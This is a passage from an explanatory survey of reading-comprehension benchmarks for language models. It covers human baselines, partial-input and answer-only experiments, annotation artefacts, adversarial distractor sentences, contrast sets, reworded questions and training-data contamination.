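Nangia and Bowman, who measured the human score on GLUE, also compared humans and systems on only the items where all five annotators agreed. Humans' lead over the systems grew by more than three points on average. Part of this increase was inevitable after selecting for agreement, as with HellaSwag. On some tasks, though, the systems also scored lower on these clear items than on the full set, which is more telling. Declerck and colleagues take this to mean that the systems had learned quirks shared by the training and test items.

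On a benchmark like SuperGLUE, "above human level" means that a system matched the official answers more often than a particular group of annotators did, given their instructions, their pay and the method used to combine their answers. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence established neither that systems had superhuman ability nor that they lacked it. Their criticism concerns the human baselines, so it still applies to them however much systems have improved since 2023.

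### Comparing how people and models read

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people read rather than how they answered questions. They tracked the eye movements of 368 people and tested whether language models could predict where those people would slow down or go back.

The key sentences were ones that mislead the reader at first, known as garden-path sentences:

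> Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial.

Most readers first think the suspect changed the file. When they reach "deserves", they realize that "the file" is the subject of that verb. A comma after "changed" prevents the mistake, so the team could measure the effect of the confusion by comparing the sentence with and without the comma.

On one influential theory, the whole cost comes from the word being unexpected. The measure of this is surprisal, which is −log₂ p for a word to which a model gives probability p. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. From 40 ordinary sentences, the team worked out how eye movements change with each extra bit, allowing for a word's length, frequency and position. They then used the models' surprisal to predict the extra difficulty in the misleading sentences. The table gives averages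 for three types of garden-path sentence, measured at the word that reveals the mistake:

| Extra difficulty compared with the clear version | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes go back | 92% more | 8% more |
| Time on the word and on rereading, when the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounted for the delay about as well as the data could show when reading went smoothly, but it accounted for almost none of the rereading. A different formula for converting surprisal into time would not have helped, because equally surprising words led to different reading times. When people went back, ordinary words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits led to about 0.8 seconds of reading and rereading, compared with 1.8 seconds for equally surprising words in garden-path sentences. *Deconstructing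 sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) also concludes that surprisal is not enough, based on a statistical model of four ways of measuring reading.

Timkey's team used 409 sets of surprisal values, but not all of them came from independent models. For instance, 152 came from eight models, each saved at 19 points during training. The models, which included GPT-2, were also small or old by current standards, and none was a current chat assistant. Larger models are unlikely to close the gap, though, because the larger models in the study predicted even less difficulty than the smaller ones.

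The result is about reading effort and doesn't show whether the models understood the sentences. People go back to correct a misreading. Most current language models can use all the earlier words each time they process a new one, so they may reach the right reading without doing anything like going back. To find out whether a model has reached it, a tester would have to ask it whether the suspect changed the file.

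## Experiments that remove part of the input

Researchers test whether a machine needs the skills that human readers think a question requires by removing something a reader would need and checking whether the machine still answers correctly. For example, a question might ask why Tom's hair was dry and offer four options: "the umbrella kept the rain off it", "the stove was broken", "Maria was late" and "he sold his coat". Someone who has never seen the story can pick the right option, so a correct answer isn't evidence of having read it.

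Sugawara, Inui and colleagues state this reasoning as a rule in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019). Let f be a system, x an item with correct answer y, and σ an operation that removes the information a given skill relies on, for example by deleting all pronouns.

- If f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, a system can solve the item without the skill.
- If f(x) = y but f(σ(x)) ≠ y, this system needed the missing material, but another might not.
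- If f(x) ≠ y, the removal shows nothing either way.

One system is enough for the first conclusion, because a single success shows that a question can be answered without the removed input. A system can also succeed by guessing, so researchers compare scores over many items with the chance level.

Some experiments train a new model on the reduced items. The score of this model, called a partial-input baseline, shows how well the answers can be predicted from the remaining text. Other experiments train a model on complete items and test it on reduced ones, which shows how well it performs when part of the text is missing.

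### Without the question or the passage

In 2018 many papers that introduced a reading benchmark did not report how well a model could do without the question or without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, supplied these baselines for five benchmarks. To make a passage useless, they replaced it with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. To make a question useless, they swapped it for one chosen at random. The table gives accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD:

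| Benchmark | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a book, blanks out a word in the 21st and offers ten candidates. Without the 20 sentences, the network still found the missing name half the time, because the sentence with the blank narrows the choice. Who-did-What blanks out a person's name in the opening of a news article and supplies another article on the same event. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network had memorized facts about the people named. The CNN questions replace names with markers. With only the passage, the network scored just five points higher on them than it would have by always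 choosing the most frequent marker.

Some of the more striking results come from weak models. Another network found missing names about as often when given only the last of the 20 sentences (22.8%) as when given all of them (22.6%). But the network in the table scored 74.9% on the same task, so the other sentences may well help a model that can use them.

Many SQuAD questions can be answered just by matching words between the question and the passage. Experiments that remove one or the other don't reveal this shortcut, because matching needs both. This limitation applies to the experiments of Kaushik and Lipton, to whom SQuAD seemed an unusually well-made benchmark.

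The two researchers recommended that every new benchmark come with such baselines, but feared that unflattering results might keep its makers from getting published. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about epidemiological documents, includes one. Without the document, Mistral Large's exact match fell from 90.1% to 4.0% on factual recall questions, but only from 64.4% to 34.7% on another set, where the answer options revealed more about the correct answer.

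Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, removed smaller parts of the input in 12 datasets. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures email system. Given the passage but only the word "When" from the question, the system still answered correctly, "November 2014", because the passage contains only one date. The system's F1 on SQuAD as a whole was 77.2 with complete questions, 44.6 with only the first four words and 25.0 with only the first two.

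The team then classed a question as hard if the system scored zero on it when given only two of its words, and if the answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard, and F1 on them was 45.2.

Part of that drop follows from how the team chose the hard questions. On *MCTest*, the system scored 34.3% with complete questions and 33.9% with only two words of each question, so it was hardly using the questions. Removing the items it got right with two words therefore removed most of the items it got right with complete questions. Its accuracy on the remaining "hard" items was 4.3%, far below the chance level of 25%.

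The team found better evidence that the split is meaningful by reading and labelling 720 questions themselves, half easy and half hard, without knowing which were which. The hard questions needed outside knowledge more often in 10 of the 12 datasets, and they needed information from several sentences more often in 10. Word matching was enough to answer 59.1% of the usable easy questions from SQuAD and 21.7% of the hard ones.

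### Clues that question writers leave behind

The premise is the obvious part to remove in natural language inference. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they have not seen, so a model given only the hypothesis should score no higher than one that always gives the most common answer.

The first large natural language inference dataset, SNLI, took its premises from photo captions. For each caption, paid workers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, or MNLI, used the same method with more varied texts and became one of the GLUE tasks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI,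 compared with about 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common answer.

The classifier relied on annotation artefacts, which are patterns in the annotators' wording that give away the answer. One caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the possible one adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one contains "not". Across the dataset, vague words were associated with entailment, added purposes with neutral answers, and negation with contradiction. The annotators' instructions may have encouraged these habits. They included "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of such hypotheses.

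Gururangan and colleagues then tested three existing NLI models, which saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with some reliance, but a model that used only the classifier's clues would have failed nearly all the items that the classifier got wrong. To score 72.7% on them, the best model must have used the premise or clues that the classifier missed.

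Deleting the easy items would not clean the data. If every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the word would become a clue to the other two classes.

A later dataset, ANLI, reduces artefacts by asking writers for hypotheses that fool a strong model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced it, reports that RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 43.3% on the second of the dataset's three rounds of items, while a version given only the hypotheses scored 42.6%. The scores are close because RoBERTa could solve so few of the items even with the premises, so they don't show that the premises are unnecessary. Removing part of the input reveals little about items that a system cannot solve.

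### A removal for each skill

Hiding a whole premise or passage does not show which reading skill an item fails to test, so in a 2019 study Sugawara's team paired each of 12 skills with a way of removing part of the input. They tested BERT with these removals on ten datasets. The table gives results for seven of the removals, with F1 for SQuAD 1.1 and HotpotQA and accuracy for MCTest. The last column gives the average change across all ten datasets, relative to the original score.

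| Change to the passage | Skill it should disable | SQuAD | HotpotQA | *MCTest* | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.5 | 63.6 | 87.8 | |
| Pronouns deleted | Resolving pronouns | 91.2 | 63.4 | 86.6 | −0.9% |
| Words like "because" deleted | Following stated causes | 91.2 | 63.3 | 87.5 | −0.4% |
| Words like "not" and "every" deleted | Logical reasoning | 91.0 | 62.1 | 85.3 | −1.3% |
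| Sentences shuffled | Following the discourse | 90.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 | −4.6% |
| Function words deleted | Using function words | 80.7 | 56.2 | 80.3 | −10.8% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | Following sentence structure | 62.1 | 43.1 | 70.6 | −21.5% |
| Only the sentence most like the question kept | Reading the rest of the passage | 68.5 | 16.9 | 50.3 | −30.4% |

Deleting the pronouns lowered BERT's score on *MCTest* by about one point, although human annotators had marked coreference as necessary for about half or more of its questions. The comparison is not exact, because the deletion left other referring phrases such as "the girl" and a reader can sometimes guess a missing pronoun. Sugawara and colleagues checked for such guessing on 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE. People could often fill in missing function words in the SQuAD passages, but they never needed those words to answer.

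The shuffling results call for more caution. In datasets where the answer is a span of text, the researchers had to keep that span in one piece, so they cut the rest of the text into pieces of the same length. If the answer is four words long, the text is shuffled in four-word pieces, which preserves much of the original word order.

BERT also answered questions that people judged unsolvable. It had correctly answered all 20 sampled RACE questions from the intact passages. When all the words in each passage were shuffled, people judged 30% of these questions solvable, but BERT still answered 75% correctly, probably by using some link between the options and the passage's vocabulary. *MCTest* has a similar weakness. BERT scored 61.6% when given the story and the options but no question, apparently because an option that fits the story is often the right one. Without the story it scored only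 32.5%.

### Surviving clues or memory

If a current language model still answers a damaged item correctly, a clue may have survived the damage, or the model may have memorized the item during training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing eight language models and several fine-tuned models, including RoBERTa, on items that a program had damaged, for example by deleting all the nouns or shuffling the words. In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label.

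The researchers measured retention, the share of its above-chance performance that a system keeps:

R = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

Here "clean" is the accuracy on intact items and "perturbed" the accuracy on damaged ones. RoBERTa got 87.8% of intact MNLI items right and 72.8% of those without nouns. With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%, so:

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

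A system that fell by the same 15 points, from 50% to 35%, would have a retention of only 10, because it started closer to chance.

| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, retention without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, retention without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
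| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons first | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from one model and 400 items per task.

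Removing nouns also made the models favour a single answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to at least 96% of the damaged items on three of the tests. Where a model's scores for each answer were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest. Without the correction, DeepSeek's retention on MNLI would be 22% instead of 49%. Mistral's answer scores were not available, so its results are uncorrected, which may be why it has the lowest figure in the MNLI column.

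MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorization seems a natural explanation for the higher retention there. Three checks gave it no support:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen filled in missing words from ANLI items nearly as often as from MNLI items, once the researchers excluded words it could copy from the other sentence.
- **Familiarity of rare words.** OLMo 3 32B found the first two rounds of ANLI the most familiar, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia. Qwen showed no such pattern.
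- **Exact copies.** The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of the models they tested, for sequences of 13 words from the items. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses rarely turned up for either.

When part of the input was removed, models kept no more of their accuracy on items whose premises a search had found in the training data than on other items. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and chance would produce about 4. But the search would have missed reworded copies, and nobody outside the companies can search the training data of the hosted models.

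The alternative explanation predicts more specifically that, on items with clue words such as "never", removing nouns should cause an unusually small drop in accuracy and removing function words an unusually large one. For example, the premise "Maria lent her umbrella to Tom" contradicts the hypothesis "Tom never borrowed an umbrella". Without nouns, the hypothesis becomes "never borrowed an", and "never" still suggests a contradiction. With only nouns and verbs, it becomes "Tom borrowed umbrella", which looks true.

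On MNLI, Qwen and the two OLMo models showed this pattern. Without nouns, they lost 2 to 7.5 fewer points on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on other items. With only nouns and verbs, they lost 2.3 to 4.4 more points on the items the classifier could solve. The hosted models did not follow the pattern, and without nouns GPT-4o lost more points on those items than on the others.

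The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that no model could have seen, because their premises are from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid known clues. The other 52 items pair earlier and later versions of a sentence. Volunteers checked the labels.

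| | MNLI-style items | Items without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Retention without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Retention with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on items in the other style. When only nouns and verbs were left, the reverse was true for all seven models tested. Memorization cannot explain these results, because the items were new. However, the new MNLI-style items may exaggerate the effect, since a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as length.

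A system can also answer without the text if it learned the answer in training. BioASQ pairs yes-or-no questions on biomedicine with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Apparently the questions contain few clues, but the models could answer many of them using biomedical knowledge from training, which also makes BioASQ a weaker test of reading.

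All eight models could draw the inference when the usual clues were absent, with 93–98% accuracy on intact items without them. A shortcut in a benchmark therefore does not show that a system lacks the ability, even if the system can use the shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that understanding is "sufficient for a high score but not necessary" on MNLI.

### Answering from the options alone

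In a multiple-choice test, researchers can remove everything except the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four language models on HellaSwag and two tests of knowledge, ARC (school science) and MMLU (57 mostly academic subjects). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

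Memorizing the answer key did not seem to be the reason. When the models saw the question with four blank options, or with the right answer printed four times, they had to recall the correct letter, and they scored barely higher than they would have by always choosing the most common one. Recognizing a plausible option by itself was not always enough either. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they must have been comparing the options.

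A model that compares the answer options can be using a trick or reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tried to distinguish the two by examining the reasoning that newer models write before answering. GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right from the options alone. In one item, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer to the question, the model chose the bottle.

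More often, the models tried to infer the question. On ARC, a model's guess matched the real question 83% of the time when it answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, though this reasoning passed three standard checks.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks:

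1. Three language models each answer from the options alone and guess the hidden question.
2. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question.
3. The tool reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

One item has four answer options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a model may choose the can because soda is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It may also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. The tool counts only the first case.

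On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but the tool reported shortcuts in only 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models. The judging model agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, so the rates for single benchmarks are approximate.

The tool may be too lenient in two ways. About 47% of the TruthfulQA questions are online, and a model that has seen a question can recall it instead of inferring it. Guessing the question may also be harmless in a test of knowledge, but in a reading test the model is still answering without the passage.

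BenchMarker also checked GoldenSwag, the cleaned version of HellaSwag, using models that had not been used in the cleaning. It reported shortcuts in 34% of GoldenSwag items and 31% of HellaSwag items. The cleaning had discarded questions that one group of models could answer from the endings alone, but stronger models could apparently still answer some of the remaining questions that way.

### Clues that removal misses and clues that models ignore

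A dataset can contain patterns that let models avoid reading comprehension even when a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding a code letter to each sentence of SNLI. An A in the premise with a B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Other combinations balance these so that no letter alone favours any answer. The code therefore doesn't help a model given only one sentence, but a model given both can use it to get every item right without understanding the text.

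Something similar happens in the real SNLI data. A BERT model given only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. When Feng's team added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. Given "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "contradiction". A camera does not contradict crying, but in similar training items, the children near a camera were smiling.

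A successful baseline can also mislead, because it shows that a clue exists but not that other models use it. This uncertainty affects estimates of s in the earlier formula for accuracy, which is the share of items that a system solves by using the ability. A hypothesis-only score of 67% on SNLI, where chance is one-third, suggests that about half the items contain a usable clue. The best NLI model that Gururangan's team tested scored 86.5% overall. If it used every such clue, s is about 0.6, and if it used none, s is about 0.8. Narrowing this range requires finding out how many of the clues the model uses.

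*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests whether models trained on complete items use the premise. It takes items that a baseline had solved without the premise and edits the premise so that the right answer changes. The models could still use the premise, even against a strong clue in the hypothesis. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, reached a similar result for multiple choice. They collected 820 common-sense questions to test whether 12 language models relied on clues in the options when they could also see the question, and found no sign that they did.

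## Experiments that alter the items or write new ones

Removing part of an item shows whether a system can answer without that part. Altering an item lets a tester apply Harding and Sharadin's test, which checks whether the system's answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. Suppose a text contains the sentence "Maria lent her umbrella to Tom" and the question is who borrowed an umbrella. The correct answer is still Tom if the tester rewrites the sentence as "Tom borrowed Maria's umbrella", but it becomes Maria if the new sentence is "Maria borrowed an umbrella from Tom".

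Testers need both edits that reword an item without changing its correct answer and edits that change the answer. A program that always answers "Tom" will give the same answer after any rewording, so testers can detect the problem only with the second kind of edit.

### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017) ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They left the right answer unchanged but added a sentence at the end of SQuAD passages, one that resembled the question without answering it. In one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. A combination of several BiDAF networks correctly answered "John Elway", but its answer changed to "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey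 number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

They made the sentences as follows:

1. A program alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
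3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Paid workers correct the grammar, and others reject any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.
5. The program tries each remaining sentence, up to five per question, and keeps the one that does the system most harm.

The average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Choosing the most harmful sentence explains part of the fall, since a randomly chosen one lowered the average only to about 47. The systems' ranking also changed. The best system on ordinary SQuAD fell from 81.1 to 39.4, while another fell from 78.5 to 46.6, the highest score on the altered passages.

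These systems had overlooked differences that mattered, treating a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about Super Bowl XXXIII because the two share many words. BERT-based systems later did better on the altered passages, but *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes its own best result on them mostly to a higher score on ordinary SQuAD, and much less to any special resistance to misleading sentences.

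### Small edits that change the answer

Winograd twins show whether a system notices a change of one word. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its original makers, edited test items by hand, usually in ways that changed the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers chose the edits without using a model, because the items would otherwise reflect that model's weaknesses.

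One edit changes a coreference example from Quoref. In the original passage, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The answer is Helm, though the sentence is not entirely clear. The edited version reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", which changes the answer to Tung-Tze.

The DROP dataset tests whether a system can combine and calculate with facts from a paragraph. Many of its questions are about which of two events happened first. The paragraphs mostly describe events in the order they happened, so a system can often answer correctly by picking the event mentioned first. The researchers reordered the events in the text or the question, or changed their dates. The model they tested, MTMSN, scored 47.3 F1 on these edits, compared with 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning. It apparently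 relied too much on the order of the text.

MC-TACO tests common sense about time. One passage describes Tom as a "dissolute alcoholic", and "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. That answer is no longer likely when the passage says instead that he keeps very healthy habits.

| Dataset | Ability | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Coreference | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
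| DROP | Combining facts and calculating | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |

The last column is the consistency score, the share of sets in which the system gets the original and every edited version right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) illustrates it with two HotpotQA questions, one asking which of two plant genera has more species and the other asking which has "less". A system that gets only one of the two right gets no credit, as when Winograd schemas are scored by pair.

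Consistency depends partly on accuracy. If every set is a pair and a system gets 80% of items right, its consistency is 80% when its errors always come two to a pair and 60% when each error is in a different pair. Larger sets are also harder to get completely right. BoolQ has nearly five edits per set and MC-TACO only one, so their consistency scores are not directly comparable.

A low score on a contrast set is more informative than a high one. Gardner and colleagues write that the sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every relevant edit and a system might fail on one that was left out.

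### Rewording the question

A reader's answer should stay the same when only the wording of a question changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five new wordings for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the school exams in RACE. They tested 34 models, most of them from 2024.

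When the wording of a question changed, the models sometimes changed their answers. On average, this happened for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Answers were least stable on RACE, the only real reading test of the six. Most models scored lower on the new wordings. On MMLU, for example, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved.

The average decline seems to have been small, though the team calls it significant. The models averaged 54% on the first set of rewordings, compared with about 59% on the original questions if each benchmark counts equally, or about 55% if each question does.

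The models' rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The original wording is therefore good enough for comparing models, even if it raises all their scores slightly.

Some of the rewordings may have damaged the questions. The researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any unfinished sentence, but many HellaSwag questions are meant to stop mid-sentence. They checked the rewordings only indirectly, through the pattern of the models' answers, and left human review for later.

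Six models in the study had almost identical scores, all near chance, apparently because they picked the same option number every time, like the program that always answers "Tom". Steadier answers went with lower accuracy among smaller models (a correlation of −0.51) but with higher accuracy among larger ones (0.79).

Two other studies from 2025 support this finding, with caveats. *RoParQ* found that larger models were usually more consistent when questions were reworded, though not fully so. It kept only questions on which a model's confidence varied with the wording, so it can't show how common the problem is. *WinoWhat* rewords WinoGrande sentences so that the blank comes last, and every model it tested did worse, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. However, the scoring also changed. The researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the blank for the original sentences,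 but the probabilities of the candidate answers themselves for the reworded ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines edits with repeated attempts to measure how reliable current models are. Google released the benchmark in November 2026. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the names, order or images. The variants require the same skill as the original, but the right answer may differ.

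The tasks are elementary ones, such as sorting a list, tracking an object through several moves or counting things in a picture. Only 18 families test reasoning and language, so the benchmark provides fairly little evidence about reading in particular.

Eighteen models each answered every prompt six times without tools. From these answers, the team estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, with no errors in the 16 answers. The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on whole families.

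A small error rate can produce a much larger failure rate under this rule. Suppose a model gets 97% of single answers right. If its errors strike at random, the chance of 16 right answers is:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

If it always fails the same 3% of prompts, spread at random over the families, repeating a prompt does no further harm, and the chance is:

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

The average is 97% in both cases, but one model is unpredictable and the other has a few fixed weaknesses. The top five models' 85.8% is much closer to the second figure, so their errors must often recur on the same prompts. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

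| Model | Single answers right | Whole families right | Reasoning and language families | Vision families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 52.2% | 21.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on families. Refusals, which the team counted as failures, account for 4.4 of those points.

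The top nine models got 83–97% of the text-only families right, compared with 64–89% of those with images. A language model used to sort the errors attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects. In about 8% of the errors, a model answered a familiar question instead of the one it was given, which matters more for reading. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the testers had changed the key condition.

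Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because in almost every family at least one of 16 answers was right. That standard is very easy to meet, since the lowest-ranked model met it in 98.8% of families but got only 18.6% of families completely right.

The failures may also have less to do with wording than the design suggests, because some variants may simply be harder than others. In most of the families that a leading model failed, it failed only one prompt, and it was often the same prompt for different models. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The makers also chose prompts that earlier models had failed, so the scores do not show how often a model would fail on everyday questions.

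### People on the same edits

People are swayed by wording too, and a drop in a model's score means little unless people do better on the same edits. Two of these experiments included people:

| Edit | People, before | People, after | Systems, before | Systems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one random misleading sentence | 92.6 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 46.6 |
| SQuAD, the most harmful of up to five | 92.6 | 79.5 | 75.4 | 36.4 |
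| Quoref contrast set | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |

Adding one randomly chosen misleading sentence lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the systems' scores by about 29, which is strong evidence that the systems of 2017 read differently from people. When Jia and Liang instead took the worst result from up to five sentences, people's scores fell by 13 points. They think this was mostly carelessness, since someone with five tries is likely to slip at least once. The score of any system that makes occasional errors would drop for the same reason, so the random sentence gives the fairer comparison.

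The Quoref result is less clear. The edits lowered people's scores by 6.8 points and XLNet's by 15.1, but people's shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled, while XLNet's grew by only half. Some of the edits probably made the text harder for anyone. The people tested were the researchers themselves, though none of them answered questions they had edited.

Humanity's First Exam has human scores for the original prompts but not for the variants. One person working alone, without a calculator or other tools, got 90.8% of them right. If human errors struck at random, someone with that accuracy would get all four prompts of a family right 68% of the time, and all 16 answers right only 21% of the time:

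0.908⁴ ≈ 0.68 and 0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21

Human errors are surely not random, and nobody has measured how often people would pass. But the 85.8% figure is not evidence that the best models are less reliable than people on these tasks. People also made the mistake of answering a familiar question instead of the one asked. When one candidate prompt asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

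The 2025 rewording studies have no human scores on the new wordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the models and how much from worse questions.

### Contamination

A model may also do better on the original wording because it saw it in training. This contamination is often unintentional. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, a common source of training text, and many benchmarks are online with their answers. Researchers also quote items in their papers. *WinoWhat* found 22 items from WinoGrande's validation set (1.7% of the set) in a public collection of training text, all in academic papers.

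The most direct check is to search the training text for the test items. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search tool for 46 terabytes of web text. It takes every stretch of 50 characters in an item, moving along one word at a time, and calculates:

overlap = stretches found in the training text / all stretches in the item

An item counts as "dirty" if its overlap is 80% or more, "suspicious" if it is from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" if it is below 20%. For example, if 34 of an item's 40 stretches are found, its overlap is 85% and it is dirty. Like other searches for exact copies, this one misses most reworded items.

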